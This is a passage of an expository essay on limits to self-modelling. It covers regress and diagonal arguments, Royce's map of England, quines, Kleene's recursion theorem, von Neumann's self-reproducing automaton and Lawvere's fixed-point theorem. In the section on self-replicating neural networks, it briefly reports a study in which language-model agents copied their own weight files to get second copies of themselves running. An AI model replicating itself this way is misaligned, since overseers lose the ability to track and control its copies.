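# Can any system have a complete model of itself? Diagonal and regress arguments

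## What it would mean for a system to model itself completely

A self-model is a part or state of a system that carries information about the system and that the system can use. A robot that stores the length of its arm has a small one, and people have a large but patchy one. A complete self-model would leave nothing out. Logicians, computer scientists, physicists and philosophers have offered many arguments that no machine, mind or physical observer can have one.

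The results seem to conflict. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove that no component of a physical system can represent the whole system completely, whatever powers of observation one adds to it. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, argues that any deterministic physical system able to run arbitrary programs can hold a complete theory of itself. Minsky (1965), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, saw no paradox in a machine with a model of itself "complete in all detail".

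These claims can all be true because they use "complete" in different senses. Svozil's complete theory is a number that encodes the system's program, while Fields and his co-authors require a representation of the entire physical system. Minsky defines an object A* as a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. The meaning of "complete" varies so easily because, under this definition, it depends on which questions the model has to answer.

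### Five questions about one small program

Consider a program a few lines long that reads a whole number greater than 0. Until the number is 1, the program keeps halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, and counts these steps. When the number reaches 1, the program prints the count and stops. It prints 10 for 26 but 111 for 27, which climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

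We can ask five questions about how completely this program models itself. Does it contain its own text? Can it record its whole present state? Can it predict what it will do? Can it explain how it works? Can it know every truth about itself, including that its reasoning is sound?

As it stands, the program cannot use its own text as data, because none of its instructions reads the part of memory where the computer keeps them. A programmer can fix this by writing the program so that it constructs its own text and then computes with it. But having the text does not imply being able to discover it. Svozil points out that inferring a system's rules from its behaviour is undecidable in general, meaning that no program solves every case.

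Even with the repair made, the text stays the same from start to finish while the state changes at every step. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, called a machine's whole state its "complete configuration", which consists of everything written in its memory, the place in memory where it is working, and the internal condition that helps determine its next move. For the small program, these are the current number, the counter and the line it has reached, none of which the text contains. Writing them down takes steps and fills memory, so the finished record describes a state that has already passed. Minsky likewise wrote that a machine cannot analyse exactly what it is doing at each moment, "for it would never get past the first step", but that with enough memory it can examine every detail of a state it recorded earlier.

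Prediction is distinct from both. The text determines the answer, 111, but nobody can see that by reading it. The obvious way to get the answer is to carry out the 111 steps, and a prediction made that way comes no sooner than the act itself. Even whether the program stops for every starting number, the_question posed by the Collatz conjecture, has resisted proof for decades. Svozil makes the general point that a machine can be deterministic, following fixed rules without exception, while parts of its behaviour remain unpredictable. A program can also predict itself without containing any of its own text. If it prints 0 whatever its input, the stored remark "my output is 0" is enough to predict every output it will ever give.

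In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Case separates a low-level self-model, such as a wiring diagram or program text, from higher-level knowledge of how the system tends to behave. His examples of higher-level knowledge are a machine knowing that it computes a strictly increasing function and a person knowing that they are grumpy on 85% of mornings. Case regards the low-level model as more basic, because a machine that has it, together with a powerful and correct mathematical theory, may be able to prove the higher-level facts. Such proofs can be hard to find even for a short program. For example, no one has proved the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple procedure reaches 1 from every positive integer. Higher-level knowledge also doesn't require a low-level model, since a person can find out the 85% figure by keeping a diary,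 without knowing anything about their neurons. Case notes that people do not see their own neural nets or synaptic chemistry.

The small program does no reasoning, so the last question requires a different program, one that proves theorems of arithmetic. That program can contain its own text, including its rules of inference. Whether those rules ever lead to a false theorem is also a fact about the program, but no line of the text establishes it. Gödel's theorems, which a later section covers, show that a large class of systems cannot prove this kind of fact about themselves. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rank three capacities from weakest to strongest: reproducing one's own text, simulating oneself for a limited number of steps, and proving oneself sound. Programs with the first two capacities exist. They note that self-proof is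 impossible for consistent formal systems.

Writers often conflate different limits on self-modeling. An appendix to *The Design and Analysis of Virtual Network Configuration*, an engineering text on mobile networks, begins with Gödel's theorem, which it paraphrases as "no formal system can describe itself with complete fidelity". It then claims that the human mind can never fully understand its own operation, and goes on to discuss a network algorithm that predicts its own future state. The paraphrase is wrong. The systems Gödel studied can describe their own formulas and proofs exactly, and his argument depends on their doing so, but they cannot prove certain truths. That limit would not stop anyone from understanding how a mind works, or stop a network from forecasting its load. The appendix later allows some error in the forecasts and treats useful self-prediction as possible, which is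 sensible engineering and does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

### Programs, functions and formal systems

Most of the proofs in this field rest on a few notions that Turing's paper made precise. A Turing machine is a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Turing's first example needs only four instructions and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. He then spelled out such tables in an alphabet of seven signs and replaced each sign by a digit from 1 to 7, so that the whole program became a single whole number. The four-instruction machine turns into

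31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

A program here is any finite text of fixed rules that we can code as a number in this way. A program can therefore take the number of any program as input, including its own. We can also list all programs in the order of their numbers.

A function assigns outputs to inputs, and it is computable if some program works out the output for every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry notes that this definition assumes an endless tape and unlimited time. So a proof that a function is not computable holds for every computer, however fast, but a proof that a function is computable doesn't guarantee that a real device can compute it, because the device may run out of memory or time. Theorems that let a program hold its own text assume the endless tape, whereas arguments that no device can record its own state usually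 assume a finite one.

Some programs give no answer for some inputs. For example, a program that looks for a whole number whose square is the input, by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, returns 3 when given 9 but searches forever when given 10. It computes a partial function, which may leave some inputs without an output, whereas a total function has an output for every input. A programmer can force a program to be total by making it stop and report failure after T steps. Zhang and colleagues limit their self-simulating program to running its own text for at most T steps, because the simulator would otherwise be partial and the theorem they rely on requires a total function. As a result, the simulation may end before anything of interest has happened.

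A formal system consists of a fixed alphabet, a set of starting statements (axioms), and rules of inference so explicit that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements, just as a witness can tell a false story that never contradicts itself.

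### Regress, counting and diagonal arguments

Arguments against complete self-models come in three main forms. Case's slides give the simplest version of one of them, the regress argument. Suppose that a machine M contains a complete model of itself. The model has to depict everything in M, including itself, so it contains a model of the model, which contains another, and so on without end. M would then have infinitely many parts, which no machine has.

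The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* entry distinguishes regresses that reveal an independent fault in a theory from regresses that are themselves the fault. Case's regress is of the first kind, because the fault it reveals is that a finite machine would need endless storage. A complete self-model that didn't need endless storage would therefore answer the argument. Case presents the argument to answer it this way, with a robot that copies its own mechanism from a mirror onto a board outside its body.

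A counting argument shows, without relying on infinity, that part of a system can't always record the complete state of the whole. A memory of three on-off switches has eight possible states. If two of the switches are used to record the state of all three, only four records are available, so at least two states of the whole must share a record. In general, if the whole has n switches and the recording part has m, then 2ⁿ states need separate records but only 2ᵐ records exist, which is too few whenever m is smaller than n. The argument assumes that all the states of the whole can occur. If the third switch always copied the first, the whole would have only four states, and two switches could record them perfectly.

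A diagonal argument takes a supposedly complete list and builds an item that differs from every entry on it. Georg Cantor published the method in 1891; Gödel used it in 1931 and Turing in 1936.

### Cantor's diagonal on a small table

Suppose a system stores four descriptions, each of which may or may not apply to each of four things. For self-models, the interesting case is when the four things are the descriptions themselves. A table can show the results, with a 1 where a description applies to a thing and a 0 where it does not.

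| | Thing 1 | Thing 2 | Thing 3 | Thing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Description 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Description 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Description 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is 0, 1, 0, 1. Flipping each digit gives 1, 0, 1, 0. This row differs from description 1 at thing 1, from description 2 at thing 2, and so on, so it is not in the table. It still has a clear meaning, because it applies to exactly those things that the description with the same number does not apply to. Storing it as a fifth description does not help, because that description is one more thing to describe. The table gains a fifth column, and flipping the longer diagonal gives another missing row.

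With four rows, counting is enough to show that some rows are missing, since there are sixteen possible rows and the system stores four of them. The diagonal method is useful for tables with infinitely many rows and columns, where a simple count no longer settles the question. Let f(m, n) be the figure in row m and column n, and let the flipped diagonal be g(n) = 1 − f(n, n). If g were row k of the table, then at column k we would have f(k, k) = 1 − f(k, k), which makes f(k, k) equal to 1/2. The table holds only 0s and 1s, so there is no such row. A fixed point of an operation is a value that the operation leaves unchanged. The number 1/2 is the fixed point of "subtract from 1", and Cantor's argument works because 1/2 can't appear in the table.

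The diagonal is a convenience. Yanofsky observes in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that the new row only has to differ from each old row in at least one place. In the table above, the new row could contradict description 1 at thing 2, description 2 at thing 1, description 3 at thing 4 and description 4 at thing 3. The result is 0, 0, 0, 0, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference then plays any real part in these arguments, and leaves the question open.

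A missing row shows that a table is incomplete only if the row belonged there. Turing described a faulty argument that no list of the computable sequences can be complete, although such a list exists because programs can be numbered. The argument starts with a table of all the endless sequences of 0s and 1s that programs can print. Flipping each digit on the table's diagonal gives a sequence that is not in the table, and the argument mistakenly assumes that this sequence is computable. To print it, a program would have to distinguish the programs that go on printing digits forever from those that stall, and no program can do that in every case. The flipped sequence is therefore not computable, and the table is complete without it.

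Partial functions avoid the contradiction because they can give no answer on some inputs. Given a list of every program, we can write a new one that takes a number n, runs program n on input n, and then gives a different answer. The new program is also on the list, say as number k. If it gave an answer on input k, that answer would have to differ from itself, so the program runs forever instead.

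In a formal system, the flipped row does belong to the table. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) sets up this table with formulas as rows, the code numbers of formulas as columns, and "is not provable" as the flip. The system can express that flip, so one of its own formulas produces the flipped row. The entry where this row meets the diagonal is a sentence that effectively means "this sentence is not provable." If the system is sound, that sentence is true but has no proof in the system.

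Physical versions of the diagonal argument build the flip into a device. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) examines set-ups in which a system can use a prediction of its own outcome during the run being predicted. It argues that no deterministic predictor that must answer by a deadline is right about every set-up in a class that allows this. The limit comes from computation rather than quantum indeterminacy, so it also applies to ordinary deterministic machines. The theorem does not establish how well a predictor can do on systems that never receive its forecast.

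## The map within a map, and programs that contain their own description

The regress argument that Case states for machines has a well-known earlier version about maps. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), an essay appended to his book *The World and the Individual*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagines levelling a patch of English ground and drawing on it a map of all England. The map must be exact, with a matching detail for every detail of the country.

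An ordinary map of England can lie on English soil without depicting itself, because it leaves out almost everything. An exact map must depict itself, since it is one of the markings on the surface of England. The part that shows the levelled ground where the map lies must therefore contain a second, smaller map, which must contain a third, and so on. An observer who found a map with no map inside it would know that the map-maker had failed to make an exact map.

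Royce granted that nobody could draw a perfect map of England within England, and that space would have to be infinitely divisible to hold one. But he pointed out that his argument doesn't depend on anyone drawing the maps one after another. If such a map exists, then infinitely many maps exist there at the same time.

### Bradley's objection and Dedekind's definition

Royce was answering the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who treated an endless series as the mark of a faulty idea. Bradley's main example concerns relations. A lump of sugar is white and hard, so suppose a relation C joins these two qualities. Something then has to join C to the whiteness and the hardness. If that is a new relation D, it needs a further relation E, and so on, in what Royce quotes Bradley as calling "the infinite process". Bradley concluded that thinking in terms of things and relations gives us appearance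 and not truth. The lecture notes *Bradley on substance, property, and relation* trace this regress, too, to an assumption, namely that relations have a reality of their own. Anyone who denies that can stop at C.

Bradley's objection drew on an older one. Aristotle allowed that we can go on dividing a line indefinitely, but he denied that the line already consists of infinitely many parts. He argued that an infinite number of parts would have no definite size and that nobody could count them. In a later version that Royce reports, someone holds a rigid rod that extends into the sky without end. If the person pulls it a foot closer, every part moves a foot closer, including the furthest part, so the rod must have an end.

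Royce's defence of the infinite relies on a definition by the German mathematician Richard Dedekind. Dedekind called a collection infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of a proper part, meaning a part that leaves something out. The whole numbers meet this definition, and no finite collection does. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches every whole number with an even number, even though the even numbers leave out all the odd ones.

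The old objections no longer work under this definition. Royce observes that people first asserted the axiom "the whole is greater than the part" about finite collections, and that it holds without exception only for them. The objection about the rod also fails. If its feet are numbered 1, 2, 3 from the hand outwards, pulling it moves foot 2 to where foot 1 was, foot 3 to where foot 2 was, and so on. Every place stays filled, and the "furthest part" in the objection doesn't exist.

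The numbers also have the structure of the maps. Royce writes out the whole numbers and then repeatedly keeps every second entry:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | … |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | … |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | … |

Each row is a part of the row above and also an image of it. The same rule produces every row. The even numbers are whole numbers, so the rule "double it" applies to them too, and the image of the whole contains an image of itself. Royce thought that a completely self-conscious mind would have this structure too, with a thought about each of its thoughts, though he admitted that no human mind has it at any one moment.

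Bradley and Royce therefore agree that an exact map of a whole inside a part of that whole requires infinitely many maps, but they disagree about whether this counts against such a map. The disagreement doesn't matter for a finite machine. If a memory has 1,000 cells, no 999 of them can include a separate counterpart for each of the 1,000, and this is clear without following the series of maps.

### Why the maps shrink to a single point

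Royce mentions that the maps within maps would cluster around a limiting point whose position one could determine exactly. Stefan Banach's contraction theorem, published in 1922, explains why. Let f take each place in England to the spot on the map that depicts it. The map lies in England, so that spot is also a place in England, and we can apply f again. If the map has scale c < 1, two spots on the map are c times as far apart as the places they depict.

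Start at any place x, and let d be the distance from x to f(x). The next step, from f(x) to f(f(x)), has length cd, the one after that has length c²d, and so on. After k steps, all the remaining steps together cover at most

cᵏd / (1 − c),

which gets as close to 0 as we like. The journey therefore closes in on one point p, and p depicts itself, so that f(p) = p. There can't be two such points. If there were, the distance D between them would have to equal cD, which is only possible if D is 0.

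The point p is a fixed point of f, just as 1/2 is a fixed point of "subtract from 1". It lies inside every one of the nested maps. A pin pushed through the map at p would enter the ground at the place shown at that point on the map. An ordinary road map of England laid flat on the ground there also has such a point, so a map can depict one of its own points correctly without being exact about anything else. The theorem requires f to draw points together and the region to have no gaps. Doubling the whole numbers spreads them apart, and no number stays in all of Royce's rows. The number 12, for instance, appears in the first three rows but not in the fourth.

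On real maps, the series ends quickly. England is roughly 600 kilometres from north to south. At a scale of one to a million, the map is 60 centimetres long and the map within it would be 0.0006 millimetres long. If the printer's smallest dot is a tenth of a millimetre wide, the second map fits inside one dot, which the printer can only ink or leave blank. A third map would be less than a hundredth of the width of an atom. In general, the nth map has length Lcⁿ, where L is the length of the country and c is the scale, and the series stops once this length falls below the smallest mark anyone can make. At a scale of one to a thousand, the map would be 600 metres long and could hold two more, of 60 centimetres and 0.6 millimetres, before the next was smaller than a dot.

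Stopping makes the map inexact, because one dot now stands for many details. Royce noted that a summary map, of the kind we always make in practice, need not contain any part that shows the map itself, but he regarded such a map as a failure to carry out the original purpose. It is still good enough for a robot that has to get its arm through a doorway.

### The premise that fails

Applied to machines, the argument looks like this:

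1. A complete self-model represents every part of the system.
2. The self-model is one part of the system, and not the whole of it.
3. To represent a thing is to contain a part-for-part picture of it, with a separate part for each part of the thing.
4. So the self-model contains a picture of itself, which contains a picture of itself, and so on without end.
5. A finite system has only finitely many parts.
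6. So no finite system has a complete self-model.

People still use this argument. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses it in a footnote to claim that an agent can't explicitly represent all of itself. The post is about how an AI could treat its own computations as events in the physical world.

The steps follow from one another, and premise 5 is true of any machine we could build. Someone could try to avoid the conclusion by denying premise 2. Royce describes a finite system of four elements, a, b, c and d, in which b stands for a, c for b, d for c, and a for d, so every element has its own image. He compares this to the symmetry of a crystal, which matches itself exactly after a rotation. But here the whole system is the picture, so no separate part serves as a model that the rest could use.

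The argument fails at premise 3. The six-word phrase "a million zeros in a row" fully describes a million digits. A description can be complete without resembling the thing described, as long as something can read it. Minsky's definition of a model also doesn't require resemblance, only that an observer can use the model to answer questions.

Royce later gave up the idea behind premise 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* entry, he had at first assumed rather uncritically that an idea copies its object. Influenced by Charles Peirce's theory of signs, he came to think that representing a thing involves selecting and emphasising some aspects of it. This doesn't show that a complete self-model is possible, since a representation that selects some aspects omits others. To refute the conclusion, we need a finite system that describes itself and omits nothing,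 at least in one stated sense.

### A program that prints itself

A quine, named after the logician W. V. Quine, is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own text. It isn't allowed to read its own source file, so it has to produce the text from what it contains.

The obvious way to write a program that prints its own source code leads to a regress. The program `print("hello")` prints the word hello. To print that program, we can put it inside quotation marks and write `print('print("hello")')`, but this prints the first program, not itself. Wrapping it in another `print` gives a third program that prints the second. Every program in this series contains the full text of its output plus a `print` command, so it is always longer than its output.

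A three-line program in the language Python succeeds:

```
t = ['print("t =", t)', 'for line in t: print(line)']
print("t =", t)
for line in t: print(line)
```

Line 1 stores a list under the name t and prints nothing. The list holds two pieces of text, which are copies of lines 2 and 3. Because the copies are in quotation marks, the computer treats them as text and does not carry them out.

Line 2 prints the characters `t =` and then the list. Python prints a list the way a programmer would write it, with brackets, commas and quotation marks, so the result is an exact copy of line 1.

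Line 3 prints each piece of text in the list on its own line, this time without quotation marks. That produces copies of lines 2 and 3, so the whole program is now on the screen.

The same words occur twice in the program, as data in line 1 and as instructions in lines 2 and 3. The program avoids the regress by printing the data twice, once with quotation marks and once without. The list contains no copy of line 1 and doesn't need one, because line 2 can rebuild line 1 from the list.

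Not counting line breaks, the program has 94 characters and the two stored pieces of text have 41. Their characters can't match one to one, so the stored text isn't an exact map in Royce's sense, and the quine does nothing that Dedekind's definition rules out for finite systems. The stored text still determines the whole program, given the instructions that use it.

Printing is only one thing a program can do with its own text. This one counts its own characters:

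```
t = ['me = "t = " + str(t) + "".join(t)', 'print(len(me))']
me = "t = " + str(t) + "".join(t)
print(len(me))
```

The second line rebuilds the text of the whole program, without line breaks, and stores it as `me`. The third line correctly prints the length of that text, 106. We could replace the third line, and its copy in the list, with instructions that search the text for a word or run it for a limited number of steps. The text in `me` is a self-model because the program uses it.

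The quine does not introspect, though. Suppose we add a comment at the end of line 3 but leave the list unchanged. The program still prints the old version, so its description of itself is now false. The description was accurate only because the programmer had made the list match the other two lines, and nothing in the program checks that they match.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this can be done for any task. Let Q be a program that takes two inputs. His recursion theorem states that there is a program p which, given an input y, does exactly what Q would do if given the text of p together with y:

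p(y) = Q(p, y).

If Q returns its first input, p is a quine. If Q measures the length of its first input, p reports its own length. If Q runs its first input for T steps, p simulates itself, as in the program Zhang and colleagues describe.

The proof requires one editing operation. Given the text of a program that takes two inputs, we can write a new program that has the first input built in and waits only for the second. This is a mechanical task, so a program can do it. Let s(x) be the text that results when we build the text of program x into x itself, as its first input. The proof then has three steps:

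1. Write a program d that takes two inputs, x and y. It works out s(x) and then runs Q on s(x) and y.
2. Let p be s(d), which is the program d with its own text built in.
3. Running p on y means running d on the inputs d and y. By the way we wrote d, this runs Q on s(d) and y. But s(d) is p, so the result is Q(p, y).

In the quine, d corresponds to lines 2 and 3, and building in the text of d corresponds to adding line 1. The text of d appears twice in p, once as the program to run and once as the input to that program. If Q never answers for these inputs, p never answers either.

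Yanofsky proves a closely related form of the theorem. If h is a computable, total rule that turns program texts into program texts, then some program n behaves exactly as h(n) does, even though the two texts may differ. This follows from Kleene's version if we let Q(x, y) run the program h(x) on y. So every mechanical way of editing programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. That program may be useless. If h adds the instruction "add 1 to the answer", then any answer n gave would have to equal itself plus 1, so the only programs whose behaviour h preserves are those that give no answer.

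Yanofsky also shows how close this theorem is to Cantor's. Both proofs take the diagonal of a table and apply the same alteration to every entry. Cantor's proof swaps 0s and 1s, which has no fixed point, so the altered diagonal can't be a row of the table. With programs, the altered diagonal is computable and is therefore a row of the table, so the alteration must have a fixed point.

Yanofsky uses the theorem that gives programs their own text to derive Rice's theorem, which limits what a program can determine from another program's text, or from its own. Some programs compute functions with a given property, such as returning 0 for every input, and others compute functions without it. Rice's theorem states that, for any such property, no program can tell in every case from a program's text whether the function it computes has the property. If one could, we could write a second program that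 used the first to test its own text, then computed a function without the property if the result was yes and a function with it if the result was no.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann reached the same solution in the late 1940s, when he asked whether a machine could build a machine as complicated as itself. Yanofsky explains that this might seem impossible because we would need a description of the machine to construct it, and so we would have to know the machine in advance.

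Von Neumann's design has three working parts and a tape. A constructor can build any machine from a description of it. A copier can duplicate any description, symbol by symbol, without carrying it out. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and then attaches the new tape to the new machine. The tape carries a description of all three parts.

When the machine starts, the constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet, because the tape doesn't describe itself. The copier then duplicates the tape and the controller attaches the copy. The second machine now has its own description and can reproduce in the same way. Like the quine, the machine uses one text both as instructions and as data to copy.

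Von Neumann worked out a detailed version on a grid of square cells, each of which can be in 29 states, and Arthur Burks completed and published it in 1966. The machine builds its offspring from the tape and doesn't need to examine itself, so if an accident damages the constructor but leaves it working, the offspring is undamaged. If the accident changes the tape, the offspring may differ and will pass the change on. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, copying it before they divide and reading it to make proteins.

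### What a program's text leaves out

One commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* called its footnote plainly false, arguing that an agent can contain an exact description of itself by quining. The reply was that a quine prints only source code, not the contents of the machine's registers (the small stores inside the processor) or main memory, or the voltages in its circuits.

A deterministic program's text and its inputs so far, together with the way the machine carries out instructions, determine what the registers and memory contain at every step. A program that has all this information can work out their contents at any earlier step by rerunning itself from the start. One commenter proposed this for a program running alone on its own hardware. Another asked whether the program would also need a record of everything the environment had sent it. It would if it received input, but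 the proposal assumed that it received none.

A rerun of this kind describes a past state. A participant who defended the footnote argued that an agent may be able to look up any part of itself when needed and still be unable to represent everything about itself at one time. The quine doesn't refute that claim, which depends on counting states. Another proposal was for a program to predict its own future state in full. The program records the size of its memory, predicts that every cell will contain 0, and then erases everything, including itself. The prediction comes true, but the erasure also destroys the prediction, so the machine never holds both the prediction and the state it describes.

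A program's text doesn't determine the voltages in the machine running it, because a circuit treats a whole range of voltages as a 1, and very different devices can run the same program. The commenter who favoured quines objected, correctly up to a point, that requiring a self-model to include voltages would rule out any self-representation, since someone could always ask for finer detail, down to the quarks.

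But some questions require more than the source code, even when they aren't about quarks. One example in the exchange was a neural network that fails to tell two kinds of thing apart. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The code specifies how the artificial neurons work and learn, but the cause of the failure probably lies in the weights, so someone has to examine them in memory to find it.

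The quine shows that a finite system can contain a complete description of its own program, so the regress argument fails for that kind of completeness. The system still can't contain a part-for-part copy of itself in one of its parts, and having the program's text doesn't give it a record of its present state or a prediction of what it will do. The defender of the footnote suggested that an agent could either keep an incomplete model, such as one limited to its source code, or build a perfect replica outside itself and consult that. The replica avoids the regress because it isn't part of the agent, but the agent has to look things up in it as it would in any other object.

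### Neural networks that reproduce their own weights

The natural neural-network counterpart of a quine is a network that outputs its own weights. Chang and Lipson built one in *Neural Network Quine* (2018). The direct approach, giving the network one output for each weight, fails when two or more units feed the final layer. With h such units and N outputs, that layer alone has hN weights, which is more than the number of outputs, and adding outputs adds still more weights.

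Chang and Lipson avoided this by having the network take the position of one weight as input and output that weight's value. Running it on every position gives all the weights. The connections that take in the position also have weights, but Chang and Lipson fixed these at random and did not require the network to reproduce them. The self-description therefore covers only the weights that training can change.

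In the trivial solution, every trainable weight is 0 and the network answers 0 to every question. To find other solutions, Chang and Lipson alternated ordinary training with a step that replaced the network's weights with its own predictions of them. The network's copy of itself was only approximate, whereas a quine's is exact. They also trained a version both to copy itself and to recognise handwritten digits, and training tended to improve the recognition at the expense of the self-copying.

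Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Replication in Neural Networks*, compared several ways for one network to process the weights of another or of itself, and found that standard training methods could produce nontrivial self-replicators. Later work on self-replicating AI mostly tested instead whether a language model with access to a computer could get a second copy of itself running. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues reported that agents based on two openly available models did so, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. These agents copied the files that held their weights, which an agent can do without representing any of those weights. Von Neumann's copier similarly duplicates a tape without carrying out the instructions on it.

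## Lawvere's theorem and what it says about self-models

In 1969 F. William Lawvere turned the diagonal calculation that Cantor's and Kleene's proofs share into a general theorem. In a commentary on the reprint of his paper, *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, Lawvere (2006) recalled that he had wanted to demystify Gödel's incompleteness theorem by deriving it from very simple algebra.

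The theorem concerns two sets, A and Y, and a table E with one row and one column for each element of A. The entry E(a, x), in row a and column x, is an element of Y. Row a is therefore a function from A to Y, and we say that a represents this function. In the language of sets, the theorem is:

*If every function from A to Y has an element of A that represents it, then every function from Y to itself has a fixed point.*

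To prove it, take any function g from Y to itself. Define a function h from A to Y by h(x) = g(E(x, x)), so that h reads the diagonal entry for x and applies g to it. By assumption, some element a represents h, which means that E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. This includes the case where x is a itself, so

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

So g leaves E(a, a) unchanged, as the theorem claims.

The contrapositive of the theorem gives the impossibility results. If some function g from Y to itself has no fixed point, then no table can represent every function from A to Y, since any table omits the function h built from it and g. Lawvere remarks that this is all the diagonal argument amounts to. If Y consists of 0 and 1, and g swaps them, we get Cantor's theorem. With the same Y and g, we get Russell's paradox if A is a collection of sets and E(a, x) is 1 when x is a member of a and 0 otherwise. Then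 h picks out the sets in A that are not members of themselves, and no set in A has exactly those members.

In ordinary set theory, only the negative version of the theorem is interesting. Higuchi's *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2026) shows that a table can represent every function from A to Y only if Y has exactly one element. If Y has two different elements, the function g that sends the first to the second and everything else to the first has no fixed point, so the table is missing some function from A to Y.

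To get a positive result, we need to consider fewer functions. Lawvere proved his theorem for a wide class of categories. A category consists of objects and the permitted maps between them, so the table has to represent only the permitted maps from A to Y, and the theorem guarantees fixed points only for the permitted maps from Y to itself.

### From a missing function to the system's own behaviour

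To read the theorem as a claim about self-models, let A be the set of descriptions a system can hold. The entry E(a, x) is the result of applying description a to description x, and Y is the set of possible results. English adjectives, for example, can describe one another and themselves. "Polysyllabic" applies to itself, but "monosyllabic" does not. If the possible results are yes and no, as in Cantor's table, then no description in A applies to exactly the descriptions in A that don't apply to themselves.

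The theorem shows that at least one function has no row in the table. A system that models its own behaviour needs a row for only one function, its own, which may not be among those missing. Yanofsky's moral, that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties", is therefore broader than the theorem establishes. The word "polysyllabic", for example, describes itself correctly without trouble.

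The table in the first section has four descriptions as its rows, 0110, 1100, 0001 and 1011. Suppose a system takes a number from 1 to 4 and answers 0, 0, 0 and 1 in that order. Description 3 predicts all four answers. The flipped diagonal, 1010, still has no row, but the system never behaves that way, so its self-model doesn't need one. Only 4 of the 16 possible behaviours have a row, but a designer or a learning process can determine which ones do.

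When a system's behaviour depends on its own descriptions, storing a correct description might change the behaviour. Suppose the system, given the number x, looks up whether description x applies to itself and repeats the answer. Its behaviour is then the diagonal, 0101, which is not a row. If we overwrite description 1 with 0101, the diagonal stays the same, because the first digit of description 1 was already 0. The system now holds a correct description of its whole behaviour. This works for any table and any choice of row.

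Now suppose the system looks up the same entry and gives the opposite answer, so its behaviour is 1010. If we overwrite description 1 with 1010, the first entry on the diagonal changes from 0 to 1, so the system's first answer changes from 1 to 0 and the new description is wrong. Overwriting any other row fails in the same way.

Higuchi points out that, for a given g, the proof uses only one row of the table, the one that would represent h. To show that a system can't represent its own behaviour, we therefore have to show that its behaviour is h or some other function missing from the table. This is true of a contrarian system, which consults a prediction of its own act and then does the opposite. The theorem leaves the question open for other systems. It also doesn't tell us how a system could find out which of its descriptions is correct, since a system can hold an accurate description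 of itself among many false ones and have no way to pick it out.

### Ways round the theorem and what they cost

Some systems need to represent every function of a certain kind. A universal computer, for example, must be able to run every program. Such systems avoid the contradiction in different ways, each with a drawback.

One way to avoid the theorem's limit is to represent only some functions. Lawvere also used his theorem to derive the logician Alfred Tarski's result that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't define truth for all of its own sentences. As Higuchi notes, this doesn't rule out defining truth for part of the theory's language, or defining it in a stronger language. But an outsider with a richer language can state facts about the system that can't be expressed in the system's own language.

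Another way is to let some answers be undefined. A universal program takes the text of any program and an input, and runs the program on that input. Its table has a row for every partial function that a program can compute, including the flipped diagonal, which gives no answer at the entry where the contradiction would arise. But the system can't always determine whether an answer is coming. *A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond* (Gonda, Reinhart and colleagues, 2023) uses a generalisation of Lawvere's theorem to derive the known result that no universal machine gives an answer for every input.

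Adding a third answer, such as "undefined" or "meaningless", isn't enough. Yanofsky illustrates this with the sentence "This sentence is false or meaningless". If it is true, it is false or meaningless, and if it is false or meaningless, it is true. The corresponding function g sends true to false and sends both false and meaningless to true, so it has no fixed point among the three answers. A program that runs forever avoids this problem because no program can carry out the step from "meaningless" to "true", which would require recognising in every case that another program will never answer.

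The remaining way is to choose the answers so that every permitted map from the set of answers to itself has a fixed point. For example, if the answers are probabilities and only continuous maps are permitted, every such map has a fixed point, including "subtract from 1", which leaves 1/2 unchanged. But the system then can't switch abruptly from one response to another when the probability crosses a threshold. Having fixed points also doesn't guarantee that a table representing every permitted map exists, although in some spaces we can construct one explicitly.

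### Scott's domains

In 1969 the logician Dana Scott began constructing spaces, now called domains, whose elements can also act as functions on the same space. Higuchi works through an example in which the elements are finite or infinite sets of whole numbers.

We can think of each set as a store of information that grows as more numbers arrive. A function from sets to sets is permitted if adding numbers to the input never removes any from the output, and each number in the output depends on only finitely many numbers in the input. Every permitted function amounts to a possibly infinite list of instructions of the form "once the input contains every number in u, output n", where u is a finite set.

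Each instruction has a code number. To find it, let p be the sum of 2ⁱ for every number i in u, with p = 0 if u is empty. The code is

(p + n)(p + n + 1)/2 + n.

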